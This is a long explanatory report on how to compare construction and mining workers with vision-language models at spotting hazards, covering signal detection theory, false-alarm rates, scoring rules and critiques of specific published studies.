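Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well an observer distinguishes two things and how readily the observer says "yes". Applied to hazards, the theory assumes that every scene gives the observer some amount of evidence of danger. The amount varies from scene to scene but is higher on average for hazardous scenes than for safe ones. In the simplest version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, the evidence for each type of scene follows a bell-shaped normal curve, and the two curves have equal width. The curves overlap because some safe scenes look more dangerous than some hazardous ones. The observer chooses a level of evidence, called the criterion, and says "hazard" whenever the evidence from a scene exceeds it.

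An observer who lowers the criterion gets more hits and more false alarms without any change in eyesight or knowledge. Observers can adjust it to suit the stakes. An examiner who would be blamed for an accident has reason to set it low, while an operator who loses production at every stop has reason to set it high. People also tend to raise it when hazards are rare, as the low-prevalence experiments showed.

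Researchers can infer the distances between the criterion and the curves from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe scenes that the observer calls hazardous. They first convert each rate into a z-score. The z-score of a proportion p, written z(p), is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV does the conversion.

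Suppose an observer has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Since 84% of hazardous scenes exceed the criterion, it must lie one standard deviation below the average hazardous scene. Since only 16% of safe scenes exceed it, it must also lie one standard deviation above the average safe scene. The two averages are therefore two standard deviations apart. This distance is the discriminability, d′. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the general formulas are:

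d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell hazardous scenes from safe ones. The second quantity, c, measures response bias as the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c indicates a leaning towards "no", as the neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* explains, and a negative c indicates a leaning towards "yes", which here means "hazard".

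Now suppose that a worker and a model judge the same scenes:

| | Worker | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | 0 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| Response bias, c | 0.51 | −0.64 |

The model's hit rate is 30 points higher, but the worker is better at telling hazardous scenes from safe ones and is more reluctant to raise an alarm. According to the theory, if the worker lowered his criterion until he found 90% of the hazards, he would raise false alarms on 40% of the safe scenes, compared with the model's 50%. If the engineers raised the model's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 10%, it would find 50% of the hazards, compared with the worker's 60%.

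The false alarms matter more when most scenes are safe. Of 1,000 scenes, suppose 20 contain a hazard:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms to check per hazard found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 12 | 8 | 98 | 9 |
| Model | 18 | 2 | 490 | 28 |

The worker has the higher d′, but a site with enough people to check 508 alarms might still prefer the model, because it finds six hazards that the worker would miss. Comparing d′ can show whether a lead in hits comes from skill or from a lower criterion, which engineers can often achieve just by changing a setting.

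The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, since z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The log-linear correction, a common remedy, adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts and one scene to each total. An observer who finds all of 20 hazards then gets a z(H) of 1.98, while one who finds all of 100 gets 2.58, so short tests lower the scores of very good observers. The assumption of equal widths can also fail, and d′ then changes as the criterion moves. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking observers how confident they are in each answer. They can then count only the confident answers, add the less confident ones, and plot hits against false alarms at each step. The area under that curve is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect observer. Zhou used such areas to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activations with its answers.

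### What the theory has shown about workers

The best-known application of signal detection theory to construction is a survey of 30 ironworkers, *Quantifying Workers' Hazard Identification Using Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Adbelhamid, Narang and Schafer, 2011). The workers looked at 18 pictured conditions in steel erection, some safe, some clearly against the rules and some in between. In one borderline case, beams hung six feet apart on a crane when the standard required seven. The "fuzzy" version of the theory allows for such cases by letting a scene be a hazard to a degree s between 0 and 1, and a worker respond to a degree r on the same scale. The smaller of the two counts as a hit, any excess of s over r as a miss, and any excess of r over s as a false alarm. If s is 0.7 and r is 0.6, the response counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.1 of a miss.

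*Analysis of Construction Safety Competencies Using Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Narang, 2006) reported an average d′ of 1.52 and found no relationship between the ability to identify hazards and age or experience. The 2011 article, apparently about the same survey, gives an average of 1.41, with a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 54%. Both describe the ironworkers as above average at telling safe from unsafe conditions and inclined to call safe conditions unsafe. An earlier pilot with ten workers, *Quantifying Workers’ Hazard Identification Ability Using Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Narang and Abdelhamid, 2006), reached the same two conclusions. These papers call this tendency "conservative", but elsewhere a conservative criterion usually means the opposite, a reluctance to say "yes".

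The degree of hazard, s, should come from an answer key, but the 2011 article took it from the worker's own answer to "How safe is this?" It took r from the answer to "How sure are you about your answer?", so the resulting hit and false-alarm rates don't measure accuracy. A worker who correctly judged a scene to be perfectly safe, and was certain of it, would have an s of 0 and an r of 1, which the formulas count as a complete false alarm. One participant has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, which under these formulas happens to anyone who is absolutely sure of every answer, even if every answer is right. Real mistakes can also go uncounted. Abdelhamid and colleagues mention that 24 of the 30 participants thought it safe to work on a scaffold ten feet up without fall protection, which the article classes as unsafe under the regulations. The formulas would not count a miss for a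 worker who was confident of this.

Neither average can therefore serve as a human baseline. The fuzzy method could still be useful if a panel of experts supplied s, because hazards come in degrees, which a yes-or-no key can't record. Adbelhamid and colleagues rightly present the work as a trial of a method, not as a finding about ironworkers.

The experiment with 77 construction workers has a sounder design. In *Reinvestigation of the Psychological Mechanisms of Construction Experience on Hazard Recognition Performance* (*Human Factors*, 2024), workers judged whether each of a series of pictures contained a hazard. Novices recognised more of the hazards than experienced workers did. The novices seem to have been better at the task, not just more willing to report a hazard, because they also had higher discriminability and the two groups showed no clear difference in response bias.

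This result differs from those of the mine panoramas and the ladder experiment by Aroke and colleagues, in which more experienced people did better. Novices' brain activity in the gamma band, a range of fast rhythms, differed more between hazardous and safe pictures, and the researchers suggest that novices may have used working memory and attention more efficiently. This could explain the result, but the recordings cannot show that it does. Experienced workers may also have defined hazards differently from the answer key. Someone who does so consistently will appear to have poor discriminability, however well he sees the scene.

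### A model that reacts to the pairing

The near and far versions of each of Zhou's scenes differ only in where the worker stands, so comparing them helps show why a machine raises false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the near version a higher hazard score in 79% of the 355 pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. Yet Qwen also flagged 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL flagged 100%. Qwen classified both versions correctly in only 47 pairs and flagged both in 253.

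Such a model could go wrong in three ways. It could fail to detect the worker or the excavator, detect both but not how far apart they are, or detect the distance but give it too little weight in the answer.

Poor vision should mostly cause misses, but 263 of Qwen's 318 errors were false alarms. Its hazard score also changed when the worker moved, so the model registered at least some information about distance. The remaining explanation is how the model weighs the evidence, which Zhou tested by erasing the worker from every scene. Qwen then flagged 11% of the scenes, compared with about three-quarters when the worker was present but far away. Adding a distant worker raised its hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker next to the machine. For InternVL the ratio was 3.2, and it flagged every scene even with the worker erased. Greater distance made little difference, as Qwen still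 flagged 66% of scenes in the quarter where the worker stood farthest away.

The models therefore seem to have learned that a worker and an excavator together mean danger. When the worker was far from the excavator, Qwen's average score was already 0.68 points above its threshold for "hazard", and moving the worker close added only 0.62 points. InternVL's average score was about 8 points above its threshold, and moving the worker close added about 1.

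Raising the threshold for reporting a hazard would only partly fix the problem. Qwen's answers to the paired scenes give a c of −0.83, a strong bias towards "hazard", but also a d′ of only 0.37. Changing the threshold changes c but not d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of scene. With the threshold set so that Qwen caught 78% of the near scenes, it correctly judged 36% of the far ones safe. Zhou then lowered the hazard score whenever a classifier reading the model's internal activations indicated that the worker was far away. At the same hit rate, the model now correctly judged 58% of the far scenes safe. Because the gain came from information already in the model, the fault seems to lie more in how it decides than in what it perceives.

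This diagnosis is well supported for the edited scenes but much less so for real photographs. On the 140 unedited pictures, the classifier that had inferred distance from the activations did little better than guessing (an area of 52%). Zhou attributes this to varied viewpoints, several workers in one picture and partly hidden people. The model may also fail to represent distance accurately in such pictures, in which case weighing it better would not help. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

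The experiment also shows how much a false-alarm rate depends on the safe scenes in a test. Qwen judged several sets of unedited photographs, and the values of d′ below follow from its answers:

| What the safe photographs contain | Hit rate on hazardous photographs | Safe photographs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, no excavator | 98% | 2% | 4.1 |
| An excavator, no worker | 98% | 34% | 2.5 |
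| Both, very far apart | 98% | 48% | 2.1 |
| Both, with no breach of the excavator rule | 93% | 89% | 0.3 |

The same model looks nearly perfect in the top row and nearly useless in the bottom one. A developer who filled a test with photographs of workers on empty ground could honestly report an excellent false-alarm rate, but the bottom row is the relevant one for a site where labourers work around excavators all day. People would probably also find the scenes in the bottom row harder than those in the top row, so a human baseline from easy safe scenes isn't comparable to a machine's score from difficult ones.

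### When observers list hazards freely

Most human baselines come from tests in which people list whatever hazards they find. Basic signal detection theory does not fit such tests because it requires a false-alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to raise one. Those chances can be counted when observers judge whole scenes, since each safe scene is one chance, but not when they list hazards in a photograph, where every harmless thing is a chance.

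The result would depend on the estimated number of harmless things in the photograph. Suppose a worker finds 60% of the listed hazards and also reports three harmless things. If the photograph holds ten harmless things, the false-alarm rate is 30% and d′ is 0.78. If it holds 1,000, the same answers give a false-alarm rate of 0.3% and a d′ of 3.00.

Measuring false alarms per image avoids the problem, because images can be counted. Uddin and colleagues had 287 workers examine two photographs each, so dividing the total number of false alarms by 574 would have given this rate. For a camera that runs all day, the equivalent would be false alarms per shift. Both rates rise in busier scenes, so a comparison needs the same photographs or shifts for everyone.

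A single pair of numbers still leaves the observer's criterion in play. Radiologists who mark suspicious spots on a scan present researchers with the same difficulty, and the usual answer there is a free-response curve. Readers mark as many spots as they like and state their confidence in each. Researchers then plot the share of real targets found against the false alarms per image, first for the most confident marks and then with less confident marks added. For hazards in photographs, invented results might look like this:

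| Reports counted | Worker: hit rate | Worker: false alarms per photograph | Model: hit rate | Model: false alarms per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" only | 40% | 0.2 | 44% | 1.0 |
| "Sure" and "probable" | 56% | 0.6 | 64% | 2.5 |
| All | 64% | 1.2 | 80% | 6.0 |

On their full lists, the model finds 80% of the hazards and the worker finds 64%. But the worker raises 1.2 false alarms per photograph in reaching 64%, while the model raises 2.5 to reach the same level. If a site could tolerate only one false alarm per photograph, the worker would find about 61% of the hazards and the model 44%.

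Before drawing such a curve, the organisers have to decide how close a mark or description must come to an entry in the answer key to count as a hit. They also need to count two reports of one trench edge as one hit, and have judges review unlisted reports before counting them as false alarms. A model's stated confidence has to distinguish its more certain reports from its less certain ones, because if it calls every report "sure", the curve shrinks to a single point.

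Another solution is to change the task so that the chances to raise a false alarm can be counted. *PARS* (Eiris, Gheisari and Esmaeili, 2018) describes training software in which students looked round a 360-degree picture of a building site and ticked hazards on a list of possible answers. Each listed hazard that was not in the picture was one chance to raise a false alarm. But people can see from the list what to look for, so their scores are not comparable with scores from free listing. Including some hazard-free photographs has fewer drawbacks and gives no hints, provided that participants know some photographs may be safe. The share of those photographs on which an observer reports any hazard is a proper false-alarm rate.

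### One score from two kinds of error

Developers usually want one number, and in machine learning it is often F1. It combines precision and hit rate, and is easiest to follow as a formula for counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

F1 does not count correct silences, so it also works for free lists. A miss and a false alarm lower it equally, which is hard to defend when a miss may leave a labourer unnoticed behind an excavator and a false alarm may only make someone glance over their shoulder. Like precision, F1 depends on how common hazards are in the test.

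A fixed penalty shows more clearly how much each error counts. Eiris and colleagues gave a point for each correct answer and took off half a point for each false alarm and each miss. They found no research on how much to deduct, so they assumed 50% for both errors to weight them equally. Their 30 students viewed each of ten panoramas for 30 seconds and averaged 30% on this scale.

With equal half-point deductions, misses and false alarms weigh the same only if correctly leaving a box empty earns a point, as correctly ticking one does. The published formula gives both points, so each error lowers the score by one and a half points, the lost point plus the deduction. In free listing, nobody can count the empty boxes. If an organiser keeps the half-point deductions but gives points only for hits, a miss still lowers the score by one and a half points, three times as much as a false alarm, which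 lowers it by half a point.

The invented worker and model from earlier show how far such choices matter. Their hit rates and false-alarm rates stay at 0.60 and 0.10 for the worker and 0.90 and 0.50 for the model. Each judges 1,000 scenes, of which either 500 or 20 are hazardous:

| Scoring rule | Worker, 500 hazardous | Model, 500 hazardous | Worker, 20 hazardous | Model, 20 hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
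| Hit rate | 60% | **90%** | 60% | **90%** |
| d′ | **1.53** | 1.28 | **1.53** | 1.28 |
| F1 | 0.71 | **0.75** | **0.18** | 0.07 |
| Half-point deductions, points for hits only | 175 | **300** | **−41** | −228 |
| Half-point deductions, points for hits and correct silences | **625** | 550 | **841** | 262 |

In the balanced test, the model scores higher on F1 and the worker scores higher on d′. With 20 hazardous scenes, the worker scores higher on F1 too, although the model and the worker have not changed. The two versions of the half-point rule also produce different rankings in the balanced test. A developer who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could nearly always find one that put the model ahead.

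Real results show the same pattern. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* compares two ways of asking Molmo-7B, a small open model, about breaches of the first ConstructionSite 10k rule. A single prompt gave 85.7% precision and a 48.0% hit rate. Taking a majority vote across ten prompts with the same meaning lowered precision to 58.2% and raised the hit rate to 79.6%. The ten prompts scored higher on F1, at 67.2% against 61.5%, despite their lower precision.

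These percentages are easier to weigh as counts. For every 100 violations, the single prompt produced 48 hits and about 8 false alarms, and the ten prompts produced about 80 hits and 57 false alarms. The vote therefore found 32 more violations but raised 49 more false alarms. It is the better method for anyone who thinks a missed violation is worse than about one and a half false alarms, as most safety managers would. In the invented case with 20 hazardous scenes, the model finds six more hazards than the worker and raises 392 more false alarms, or about 65 for each extra hazard. A manager can weigh 65 needless checks against one hazard, but can't make that comparison from an F1 of 0.07.

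Counts of hits, misses and false alarms also let readers check the arithmetic. For another model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the same paper gives a precision of 67.2%, a hit rate of 98.0% and an F1 of 72.6%, but the first two figures imply an F1 of 79.7%. With the counts, readers could work out which figure is wrong.

Averaging over types of hazard can also hide false alarms. *SafeBuild-Bench* sorts scenes into 19 categories and reports accuracy and macro-recall, which is the average of the hit rates for each category. Macro-recall stops common hazards from dominating the score. But if "no hazard" is one of the 19 categories, a model that named every hazard correctly and never recognised a safe scene would still have a macro-recall of about 95%.

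The weight of a false alarm relative to a miss also changes as false alarms accumulate. The first of the day takes up a few seconds of an operator's time, but the fiftieth may lead him to switch the system off, after which it misses every hazard. Zhou notes that alarm fatigue is a recognised reason why operators disable warnings. A fixed penalty per false alarm cannot represent this, so for live alarms it is better to set a maximum number of false alarms per shift and compare hit rates within that limit.

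### Weighting hazards by severity

All these rules count a trip hazard and an unstable rock face as one hazard each. Weights can correct this, but the people who set them have to decide what severity means. The accident figures that Eiter and colleagues compiled for US metal and non-metal mines from 2009 to 2015 include these four classes:

| Class of accident | Fatal and lost-time accidents | Fatal accidents |
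|---|---|---|
| Falling, rolling or sliding rock | 87 | 22 |
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 1,370 | 30 |
| Slip or fall of a person | 4,655 | 14 |
| Handling material | 6,473 | 0 |

Suppose a quarry scene contains one hazard from each class. Anna reports the truck, the slippery step and the awkward load but overlooks the loose rock. Ben reports only the rock. Their weighted hit rates depend on where the weights come from:

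| Weight for each hazard | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 25% |
| Number of accidents in its class | 99% | 1% |
| Number of fatal accidents in its class | 67% | 33% |
| Share of accidents in its class that were fatal | 9% | 91% |

Each of these weights is sensible. The number of accidents shows where people get hurt most often, and the fatal share shows how bad an accident is likely to be. The number of fatal accidents combines the two, but it also reflects how many trucks and rock faces there are in the whole industry, which has little to do with the danger in this scene. It also gives the awkward load no weight, although accidents in that class injured thousands of people.

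The choice of weights should depend on the system's purpose. A camera that warns of immediate danger to life needs weights based on how likely an accident is to kill. Software that helps a manager plan next month's repairs could reasonably give more weight to common injuries. In either case, the organisers should fix the weights before anyone takes the test. They should also publish separate hit rates for potentially fatal hazards and for the rest, because a good weighted average can hide a missed fatal hazard, such as a dangerous rock face.

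False alarms also vary in how much disruption or danger they cause. A wrong line in a report takes a manager a minute to dismiss, while a false alarm that stops a driverless excavator halts the work, and the sudden stop could put someone in danger. A score that weights misses by severity should therefore weight false alarms by their consequences too.

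## How do current models compare with people?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *How Reliable Are Large Language Models?* (Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), which tested five AI models on the 16 construction photographs that 287 US workers had searched for hazards in an earlier study. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers told each model that it was a construction safety expert, showed it the photographs one at a time and asked for all potential hazards. They then compared its answers with a list of 120 hazards compiled by safety professionals.

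On average, the models found 30% of the hazards, and 31% of the hazards they reported were in the answer key. Their hit rates ranged only from 29% to 33%, but precision ranged from 25% for GPT-4o to 42% for Claude. The professionals listed an average of seven or eight hazards per photograph, so a typical answer contained about two of those and another five that they had not listed.

### Were the models as good as untrained workers?

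The workers found about 43% of the hazards, about 13 percentage points more than the average model and 10 more than Gemini, which had the highest hit rate. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless describe the models' performance as comparable to that of people with "no prior intervention or training". The scores look comparable only if the workers' score gives all seven types of hazard equal weight, which lowers it to 31%. That figure shouldn't be compared with the models' 30%, because the models' score is an average over whole photographs, in which gravity and motion hazards outnumber the rest.

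"Untrained" is also misleading. The workers averaged 13 years in construction, and they apparently all came from sites that offered safety training. The word seems to mean only that nobody had given them special help for the test. Chaudhary and colleagues cite three references for the remark, but two are the same article, about crews who tried a memory aid based on energy sources. The third is the study of the 287 workers.

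The 13-point gap is only approximate, because the two tests differed in several ways. The models' answer key listed 120 hazards and the workers' listed 115, but this matters little. A model that found 36 hazards, none of them among the five extras, would score 30% on the longer key and 31% on the shorter one. Each worker saw two photographs, while each model saw all 16, apparently in one conversation, so its earlier answers could have influenced later ones. The researchers also asked the models, but not the workers, to act as experts.

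The biggest difference is how unlisted hazards were treated. The key could include hazards that workers had noticed and the professionals had not, but anything new from a model counted as a false alarm. Some of the models' false alarms may therefore have been real hazards, but Chaudhary and colleagues left examining them in detail for later work. Nobody counted the workers' false alarms, so there is no human precision figure to compare with the models' 31%.

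### The same photographs with more help

Later in 2025, *Prompt to Protection* (Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues) tested five models on these photographs with three kinds of instruction. The first was the bare request used before. The second added the list of ten energy sources, with examples of each. The third added three of the photographs with their hazards marked, and told the model to describe each new scene before naming its hazards. AI researchers call these zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, although the second included no example photographs.

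| Model | Bare request: precision | Hit rate | F1 | Energy list: precision | Hit rate | F1 | List and worked examples: precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.0% | 28.8% | 0.339 | 46.6% | 61.9% | 0.524 | 55.2% | 79.8% | 0.646 |
| GPT-4.5 | 31.5% | 37.6% | 0.339 | 59.9% | 69.9% | 0.623 | 59.2% | 85.7% | 0.693 |
| o3 | 28.9% | 32.6% | 0.308 | 56.5% | 72.2% | 0.629 | 56.1% | 75.8% | 0.641 |
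| GPT-4o | 24.7% | 29.9% | 0.269 | 33.2% | 68.4% | 0.441 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 0.576 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 30.9% | 32.8% | 0.312 | 39.7% | 62.2% | 0.468 | 55.5% | 72.7% | 0.625 |

With the bare request, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini score the same as in the first study, to the nearest percentage point. The scores probably come from the same answers, so they do not independently confirm the earlier result.

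The energy list roughly doubled the models' average hit rate, from 32% to 67%, and the worked examples raised it to 77%. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that models with this help performed better than people had in earlier studies. But the 287 workers had no list, and they did better than the models did without help. If the list helped workers as much as the energy board helped crews at planning meetings, they would also reach 67%.

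The list also affected the models differently. At 7.5 hazards per photograph, the averages imply that GPT-4.5 went from about three hits and six false alarms to five hits and three or four false alarms. Because false alarms fell as hits rose, a greater tendency to report hazards cannot explain why it matched the key better. GPT-4o went from about two hits and seven false alarms to five hits and ten false alarms, so much of its gain may have come from reporting more items.

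Even GPT-4.5's improvement does not have to mean better recognition of danger, since the answer key was itself based on the energy list.

The effect of the worked examples is harder to judge because they gave the models the answers to three of the 16 photographs, leaving only 13 for scoring. If GPT-4.5 had found 40% of the hazards in those three with the energy list alone, its average for the other 13 would have been 77%, compared with 70% for all 16, and nearly half of its apparent gain from the examples would disappear. Scoring all three conditions on the same 13 photographs would remove this uncertainty.

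Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the 30% figure is too old to support a claim about what AI can do now. The effect of the instructions still matters to anyone designing a test, because the same GPT-4o model scored well below the workers with one prompt and well above them with another.

### Choosing an answer or finding a hazard

Newer models score much higher, mostly on easier kinds of question. In *SafeSceneReason*, Zhu and colleagues gave eight models 1,000 questions and marked an answer correct only if the model picked the right option. The collection favours four-option questions, and many come from the pictures and text of official accident reports. On the 84 questions about identifying hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.3%, GPT-5.5 85.7% and Claude Fable 5 77.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 73.8%, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored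 53.6%.

The scores are imprecise because there are so few questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 94%, and Claude Fable 5 answered 65, which gives about 67% to 85%.

None of these figures can be compared directly with the workers' 43%. Someone choosing from four options gets about a quarter right by guessing. If a model guesses at random whenever it cannot identify the answer, a score of 77% means that it identified about 70% of the answers. The options also point out hazards that people might otherwise miss. A worker who would never have mentioned a gas cylinder may pick it when "stored gas under pressure" is one of the choices. Zhu and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows whether a safety professional would score 70% or 95%.

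Practice with this kind of question also makes a large difference. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on about 8,800 other questions from the same collection, giving it only the letter of each correct answer. Its score on hazard identification rose from 49% to 77%, level with Claude Fable 5. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to take the test. Across all questions, the untrained model was right 52% of the time when the correct option was A, but only 32% to 34% of the time when it was B, C or D. People who take the test to set a baseline should get practice questions too.

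### Saying whether a scene is safe

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, set a less guided task. A model had to say whether a picture of a laboratory showed a hazard, then count and name any it found. An image generator made the 1,207 pictures. About 451 show a hazard such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection, and 756 show none. Because the test includes safe scenes, the published precision and hit rates also yield approximate false-alarm rates and values of d′:

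| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate from a written description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 7.7% | 2.5 | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 8.9% | 2.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 0.6% | 2.6 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 95% |

Gemini 3 Pro found far more hazards than Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, because it had a lower threshold for answering "hazardous". The two were about equally good at telling hazardous scenes from safe ones. All the models in the table leaned towards "safe", though Gemini did so only slightly, while the small models in the worker-and-excavator study leaned heavily towards "hazardous". The instructions may be part of the reason, because Chakraborty and colleagues told the models to judge only what was directly visible and not to infer general laboratory risks.

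Gemini 3 Pro also had an unusual advantage because it helped select the test pictures. The generator produced 1,970 pictures, and Chakraborty and colleagues kept only those in which Gemini 3 Pro detected exactly the intended hazards. In a sample of 394, it rejected 125 pictures that human annotators had accepted, including some that clearly showed their hazards, such as a torn glove. The test therefore probably contains few hazards that the model has trouble detecting, and Gemini's 86% score is probably too high.

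The same models did much better when given a written description of the scene instead of the picture. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that models can identify dangerous arrangements but have difficulty working out from an image how objects are arranged. This is plausible, but each description lists only the objects that matter, so it also removes the need to search. People would presumably do better with such a list too. The study has no human score for comparison because the annotators already knew which hazards they were checking for.

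### Grading danger

Two other tests require models to judge how serious a hazard is as well as recognise it. Liu and colleagues showed models single frames from industrial inspection robots and had them describe the scene and choose one of four safety grades. Of the 1,250 test frames, 999 were normal, so a model that graded every frame as safe would be right about 80% of the time. GPT-5.2 misgraded more than 30% of the normal frames, or at least 300. Even if it had caught all 251 abnormal frames, fewer than half of its alarms would have been correct.

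Some errors occurred because the model misidentified the site. GLM-4.6 mistook coal-handling areas for oil and chemical plants and then applied the wrong safety standards. A plant's own inspector would be very unlikely to make that mistake, and a developer could prevent it by telling the model which site the robot is on. Liu and colleagues found that some models raise too many alarms for practical use, but they report no scores for people on the same frames, so it is unclear whether an inspector would raise fewer.

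*Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026) used people only to provide the answer key. Four safety experts, each with 30 years' experience, rated the danger in 102 construction images, half from the internet and half from sites in Sicily. GPT-4o, by then an old model, rated each image from 0 to 1. Images counted as hazardous if the experts' average rating was at least 0.4, and GPT-4o agreed with the experts on about 70% of the hazardous images.

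GPT-4o agreed with the expert panel on 70% of hazardous images, but this doesn't show how well any one expert would have done. La Fata and colleagues published the ratings, so a baseline could be calculated by scoring each expert against the average of the other three, and the model against the same averages. GPT-4o's 70% would look poor if the experts agreed with one another on 95% of hazardous images, but close to expert level if they agreed on 72%.

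### Finding hazards with a reference library

The best result on an open task comes from a system that retrieves labelled examples. For *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026) built a library of 1,040 construction images with their hazards labelled. For each new photograph, the software retrieves the five most similar images and passes their labels to GPT-4V, an older model. GPT-4V checks whether the photograph itself shows the conditions for each of ten kinds of hazard. After this check, the software looks up safety regulations and writes a report.

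The full system had a hit rate of 89.6% and a precision of 93.9% on 260 new photographs containing 421 labelled hazards. That is about 377 hits, 44 misses and 25 false alarms. GPT-4V alone, when simply asked to list the hazards, had a precision of 45.1%. Old models can therefore perform well with the right support.

The 89.6% is still not comparable with the workers' 43%. The system had to pick the right kinds of hazard from a list of ten, while the workers had to come up with specific hazards themselves. The system also received five labelled examples for every photograph. Orooje and colleagues made sure that no site or project appeared in both the example library and the test set, but both drew on the same three image collections. The library might not contain such useful examples for a company whose sites look different.

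The mix of hazards also helps the system's overall score. Falls, slips and trips, and being struck by something account for 296 of the 421 hazards, or 70%. There are only six noise hazards and one fire or explosion hazard, so missing all seven would barely change the score.

The rule that prevents false alarms could also cause misses before work begins. The software confirms a hazard only if it detects unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and a failure of organisation or control. Read strictly, this rule would leave an open edge with no guardrail unreported until a worker went near it. A pre-shift examiner is supposed to find that edge while nobody is there.

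The experiment tested nine software configurations and no people. Two safety professionals commented on the reports but did not search the photographs for hazards themselves. However, the data may already include a small human baseline. Two annotators, with three and four years' experience, independently labelled 52 of the photographs and agreed closely on the type of hazard (kappa 0.86). Scoring each annotator's labels against the other's would show what hit rate a person achieves under the same rules.

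### Hazards that both people and models miss

In the first study of the 16 photographs, the models did best on hazards such as falls, excavations, confined spaces and being struck by something. They did worst on noise, weather, ergonomics, radiation and pressure. Chaudhary and colleagues say that construction workers show a similar pattern.

The workers' results support this for pressure and radiation hazards, of which they reported 15% and 5.5%, respectively. The evidence is weaker for noise, which has no figure of its own. Noise would fall among the hazards outside the four leading causes of death, and crews found 18% of those. The ranking of the models' results is also rough because it uses total hits and misses instead of hit rates, so common types of hazard had more chances to appear near the top.

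Chemical hazards may be another shared weakness. Workers reported only 8.5% of them. Chemical hazards were not among the models' five worst types, but in an earlier run of the *SafeSceneReason* questions, Kimi K2.6 answered only 44% correctly on chemical toxicology, compared with 78% on construction. In the same run, it answered five of the six questions on noise and hearing correctly. Six questions are too few to show much, but a model could easily answer questions about noise correctly and still fail to mention it when asked an open question.

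The photographs explain only part of the pattern, since they don't capture sound or show ultraviolet light. The energy list more than doubled GPT-4o's hit rate with the same pictures, so the model must have been able to infer from them many of the hazards it had missed without the list. A person can likewise infer noise from a saw, or harmful light from a welding torch, if prompted to consider them.

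Shared weaknesses reduce the value of using a model as a second pair of eyes. Suppose a model has exactly the workers' hit rate for each type of hazard, and that within each type its misses are unrelated to theirs. A worker and the model who both examined all 16 photographs would then find, on average:

| Type of hazard | Hazards in the key | Worker alone | Worker and model together |
|---|---|---|---|
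| Gravity | 46 | 28 | 39 |
| Electrical, temperature and motion | 46 | 20 | 31 |
| Pressure, chemical and radiation | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 115 | 50 | 74 |

The model raises the combined hit rate from 43% to 64%, but only two of the 24 hazards it adds are pressure, chemical or radiation hazards. Nineteen of the 23 hazards of these types remain unreported. The real gain could be smaller for every type, because people and models may both find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones.

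A model can score well overall and still miss most hazards of a particular type. GPT-4.5's best hit rate was 86%, which means it missed about 14 of the roughly 98 hazards in 13 photographs. Around 19 of the 98 would have been pressure, chemical or radiation hazards, so the model could have missed most of those. The follow-up study does not break down the results by hazard type.

Chaudhary and colleagues recommend that a competent person confirm or dismiss each hazard the model flags. This review would remove false alarms, but it would not catch hazards the model missed.

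A model with a much lower score could be more useful as a second check if it had different strengths. For example, a model that found half of the pressure, chemical and radiation hazards and nothing else would have a hit rate of 10%. It would add about ten hazards of the types that workers almost never report, while the model in the table adds two. It would add fewer hazards in total, so the better choice would depend on how serious the extra hazards were.

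For some of these types, the best second check may be an instrument such as a sound-level meter or gas detector, which can detect hazards that people and models both miss in a photograph. Many of the robots in Liu and colleagues' study carry microphones, thermal cameras or gas sensors, but the models tested were given only a single ordinary video frame.

Buyers who want a model to back up their staff should therefore ask how many hazards the model finds that their staff miss. This requires results for each hazard from both people and the model. Uddin and Albert worked on both the worker study and the model studies, so these results may already exist for the 16 photographs, but the test would have to be rerun on current models, with and without the energy list.

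## Which people, or teams, should a machine be compared with?

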